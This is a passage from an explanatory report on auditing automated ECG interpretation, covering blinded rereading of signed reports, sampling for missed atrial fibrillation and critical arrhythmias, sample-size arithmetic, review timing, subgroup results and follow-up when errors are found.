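
### Rereading a sample of signed reports

To measure the uncorrected-error rate, experts have to reread ECGs without seeing the software's answer or the final report. Lindow's experts could not be fully blind, because every ECG they received had a computer reading of AF or flutter. The third expert looked only at ECGs whose readings the first two considered wrong, and so never saw any errors the first two had accepted. The real number of errors may therefore have been higher than 89.

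A hospital can avoid both problems by mixing ECGs with and without an AF label and sending every disagreement to a third expert. The next table uses hypothetical numbers to show a possible yearly sample for a hospital whose software reports AF or flutter 1,000 times a year.

| ECGs to reread | Number | What the experts look for |
|---|---|---|
| AF or flutter readings that physicians accepted | 300 of 940 | Errors left uncorrected |
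| AF or flutter readings that physicians changed | All 60 | Errors corrected, and right readings made wrong |
| Readings without AF or flutter that physicians accepted | 500 | AF or flutter that both the software and the physician missed |

A clerk or a script removes the patient's name, the automated reading and the final report from each ECG, then shuffles the ECGs. Two experts independently diagnose each one. At one minute per ECG, reading all 860 takes the two experts about 29 hours combined, not counting the third expert's time. The auditors then match the diagnoses to the stored readings and reports.

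Suppose that 12 of the 300 accepted readings turn out to be false (4%), and that physicians were right to change 50 of the 60 others:

- Errors left uncorrected: 940 × 4% = about 38
- Errors corrected: 50
- Uncorrected-error rate: 38 ÷ (38 + 50) = 43%

The hospital could accurately report that 96% of accepted readings were correct, even though its physicians missed almost half of the software's errors. Auditors who reread only the accepted reports could have calculated the first figure but not the second, because they would not have counted the 50 errors that physicians corrected.

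The 43% is an estimate from a sample of 300 with 12 false readings, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 56%. This sample is far too small for the hospital to tell whether a new review screen has cut the rate from 43% to 35%.

An audit finds more errors for the same effort if it samples more heavily from the types of reading that are most often wrong. The Swedish program was wrong on 34% of its flutter readings (27 of 80) and 7% of its AF readings (62 of 908), although false AF readings were more numerous. Rereading 100 of each would find about 34 false flutter readings and seven false AF readings. To estimate the overall error rate, the hospital would have to weight the results by how often each label occurs, because flutter would otherwise count for too much.

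The experts will not always agree. The Norwegian screening trial NORSCREEN set out to measure agreement between cardiologists on patch recordings because earlier studies of single-lead ECGs had found only moderate reliability, according to *Reliability of continuous single-lead patch ECG interpretation for atrial fibrillation detection* (2025). If the experts cannot agree on a rhythm, the auditors should record it as disputed and calculate the rate twice, once with the disputed readings counted as errors and once without.

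### Looking for arrhythmias the software missed

An audit of ECGs labelled AF can't find AF that the software labelled as something else. Stephen Smith, an emergency physician and the first author of the Veritas study, describes such a case in *I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*. A computer had labelled an ECG "sinus rhythm", but Smith noticed regular atrial waves in lead V1 and diagnosed atrial flutter. He called the patient's physician, who ordered another ECG. The computer also labelled that one sinus rhythm, and a physician had already signed it when Smith saw that it was probably AF. A later ECG confirmed AF. A search for AF labels alone would have missed both of the first two ECGs.

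Randomly sampling the readings that report no AF is the only way to estimate how often a program misses it, but the sample will contain few cases. To measure how much AF two programs missed, Smith and colleagues had blinded experts read a separate set of 1,473 randomly selected ECGs, of which only 39 showed AF. Sensitivity was 92% for Cardiologs and 87% for Veritas, which corresponds to three and five missed cases, a difference of two ECGs.

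The auditors also have to decide in advance what counts as an important miss, because the definition can change the miss rate. JournalFeed's *Are Computer ECG Reads Better Than Emergency Physicians?* summarises a review of 989 ECGs that a computer had called normal. The cardiologists' final readings differed in a clinically significant way for 60 of them (6.1%), mostly because of changes after the QRS complex rather than the rhythm. But none of those 60 patients needed an emergency heart catheter procedure within four hours of arriving, the outcome the researchers had chosen beforehand, so the miss rate by that measure was zero.

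Staff sometimes miss an arrhythmia that the software has found. *Datawarehouse-enabled quality control of atrial fibrillation detection in the stroke unit setting* describes an audit that used stored monitor alarms and ECG traces from 109 stroke patients. Reviewers judged 427 of 717 atrial fibrillation (AF) alarms to be true (59.6%). They then checked whether the patients' doctors had diagnosed AF by discharge.

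Of the 109 patients, 62 already had an AF diagnosis on admission and 20 received one during their stay. In four others, a true alarm went unnoticed. None of the four went home on long-term anticoagulants, although the discharge letters of two mentioned possible reasons to avoid them. These four were 3.7% of all the patients and 8.5% of the 47 with no earlier diagnosis. If all 20 new diagnoses were correct, doctors missed AF in four of the 24 patients with new AF, or one in six.

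This kind of audit takes little work once a hospital stores its alarms with the traces. It can't find AF that never set off an alarm, so a random sample is still needed.

### How many clean recordings are enough

Dangerous arrhythmias are much rarer than AF, so finding no missed cases in a small sample of long recordings can be falsely reassuring. As an illustration, suppose that 3.2 of every 1,000 recordings not flagged for a critical arrhythmia contain one. The figure comes from DRAI MARTINI, but *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* reports it per 1,000 patients, not per 1,000 unflagged recordings.

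- Chance that one unflagged recording is clean: 1 − 0.0032 = 0.9968
- Chance that all 300 in a sample are clean: 0.9968³⁰⁰ = 38%

A clinic could therefore reread 300 recordings, find no missed critical arrhythmias, and still have a system that misses them at this rate. To rule out this rate with 95% confidence, the clinic would need to reread about 940 recordings and find no misses, because a system with this rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

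| Recordings reread, all clean | Chance of this result if 3.2 per 1,000 hide a critical arrhythmia | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 38% | 10 per 1,000 |
| 500 | 20% | 6 per 1,000 |
| 940 | 5% | 3.2 per 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 1.5 per 1,000 |

A quick way to get the last column is to divide three by the number of clean recordings. For 300 recordings, that gives 1%, or 10 per 1,000. This works only when the sample contains no misses. If the clinic finds one miss in 300, its best estimate is 3.3 per 1,000, but the real rate could plausibly be from well under one to about 18 per 1,000.

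Even a good system can fail the test of 940 recordings. If the software missed critical arrhythmias in only 0.5 of every 1,000 unflagged recordings, the sample would contain at least one miss about 37% of the time. The clinic should decide beforehand how to respond to a miss, such as by extending the sample, so that nobody is tempted to explain it away.

The calculation also assumes that the rereaders find every hidden arrhythmia. If they find only 80%, the clinic needs about 1,170 clean recordings instead of 940. The rereaders should therefore search the full recording, not just a few random strips.

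If a technician needs an hour to scan each recording, scanning 940 takes almost six months of full-time work. Several clinics that use the same recorder and software version could share the task. They could also run the recordings through a second program and have experts check what it finds. This would be much faster and could still reveal real misses, but finding none would be less reassuring than after a manual scan, because both programs could overlook the same arrhythmia.

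### Time per review

Most reporting systems can log when a reviewer opens an ECG and when they sign it. The hospital can use these times to compare how often errors go uncorrected in quick and slow reviews. If physicians leave 60% of errors uncorrected when they sign within ten seconds and 30% when they take longer, time pressure is a likely cause. But difficult traces also take longer, which could hide the effect of rushing, so the comparison works best between similarly difficult traces. The log also overstates review time when a reviewer leaves an ECG open while doing something else, such as answering the phone.

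Auditors should also measure the delay between the recording and the corrected report. If an overreader removes a false AF label two days later, the patient may already have started an anticoagulant. In an emergency department, auditors should look separately at the bedside doctor's reading and the final report, and check that somebody told the doctor about the correction.

Separate results for nights and weekends can also be useful, but the hospital should group ECGs by when they were reviewed rather than when they were recorded. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians changed 32.0% of reports on ECGs recorded outside normal hours and 30.4% of the others. This small difference is weak evidence about tired reviewers, because a physician may overread a midnight ECG the next morning.

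### Results by reader and patient group

Results for individual readers are usually too uncertain to use, as in a test with seeded errors. If 20 physicians share the 88 errors in the yearly example, each sees four or five. A physician who leaves two of five uncorrected has an observed rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 77%. The hospital would get steadier results by comparing groups, such as cardiologists with other physicians, or by combining several years.

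Even a reliable difference between readers can be unfair. A physician who overreads for the pacemaker clinic will meet more misread ECGs than one who covers routine checks before surgery. At NewYork-Presbyterian, physicians revised 13.2% of the computer's rhythm statements overall, but only 7.8% when they left out patients with pacemakers. (Bae's 7.8% measures something else, and the match is a coincidence.)

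Excluding pacemaker patients from an audit would make the results look better but hide a dangerous error. The software may report only the pacing in a patient who also has AF and needs treatment to prevent a stroke. Smith and colleagues included pacemaker patients for that reason, while an earlier study they cite had excluded them.

The hospital should therefore report results separately for people with pacemakers and for other groups in which errors would be common or especially harmful. Rare groups need extra sampling. If 5% of ECGs come from pacemaker patients, a random sample of 300 ECGs would include about 15 from these patients, too few for a reliable estimate.

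### When the audit finds an error

Some of the errors will involve patients who are still taking the wrong drugs or are not taking one they need. The audit plan needs to name a clinician who can look up the patient and contact the treating doctor, as Smith did. A missed complete heart block requires a phone call the same day, so the rereading should happen every week or month, not once a year.

Anticoagulation clinics can also catch wrong AF diagnoses. Sweden refers every patient who starts anticoagulants to such a clinic, and five of the 12 wrongly treated patients received the correct diagnosis there or at a follow-up. Lindow and colleagues suggest having skilled ECG readers at the clinic overread the ECGs. These readers would see far fewer ECGs than someone who overreads for a whole region, and at the point when an error matters most. But patients whose AF both the software and the doctor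 missed would not be referred to the clinic.

Small clinics will struggle to run an audit alone. The Swedish study covered 31 health centres for six months and found 89 false readings, or about three per centre. With only three errors, a single centre could not tell whether 20% or 80% of its false readings go uncorrected. The study was possible because all 31 centres used the same ECG system and stored their recordings in one database. A group of clinics that wants to audit its reviews could start by arranging a common ECG system and database.
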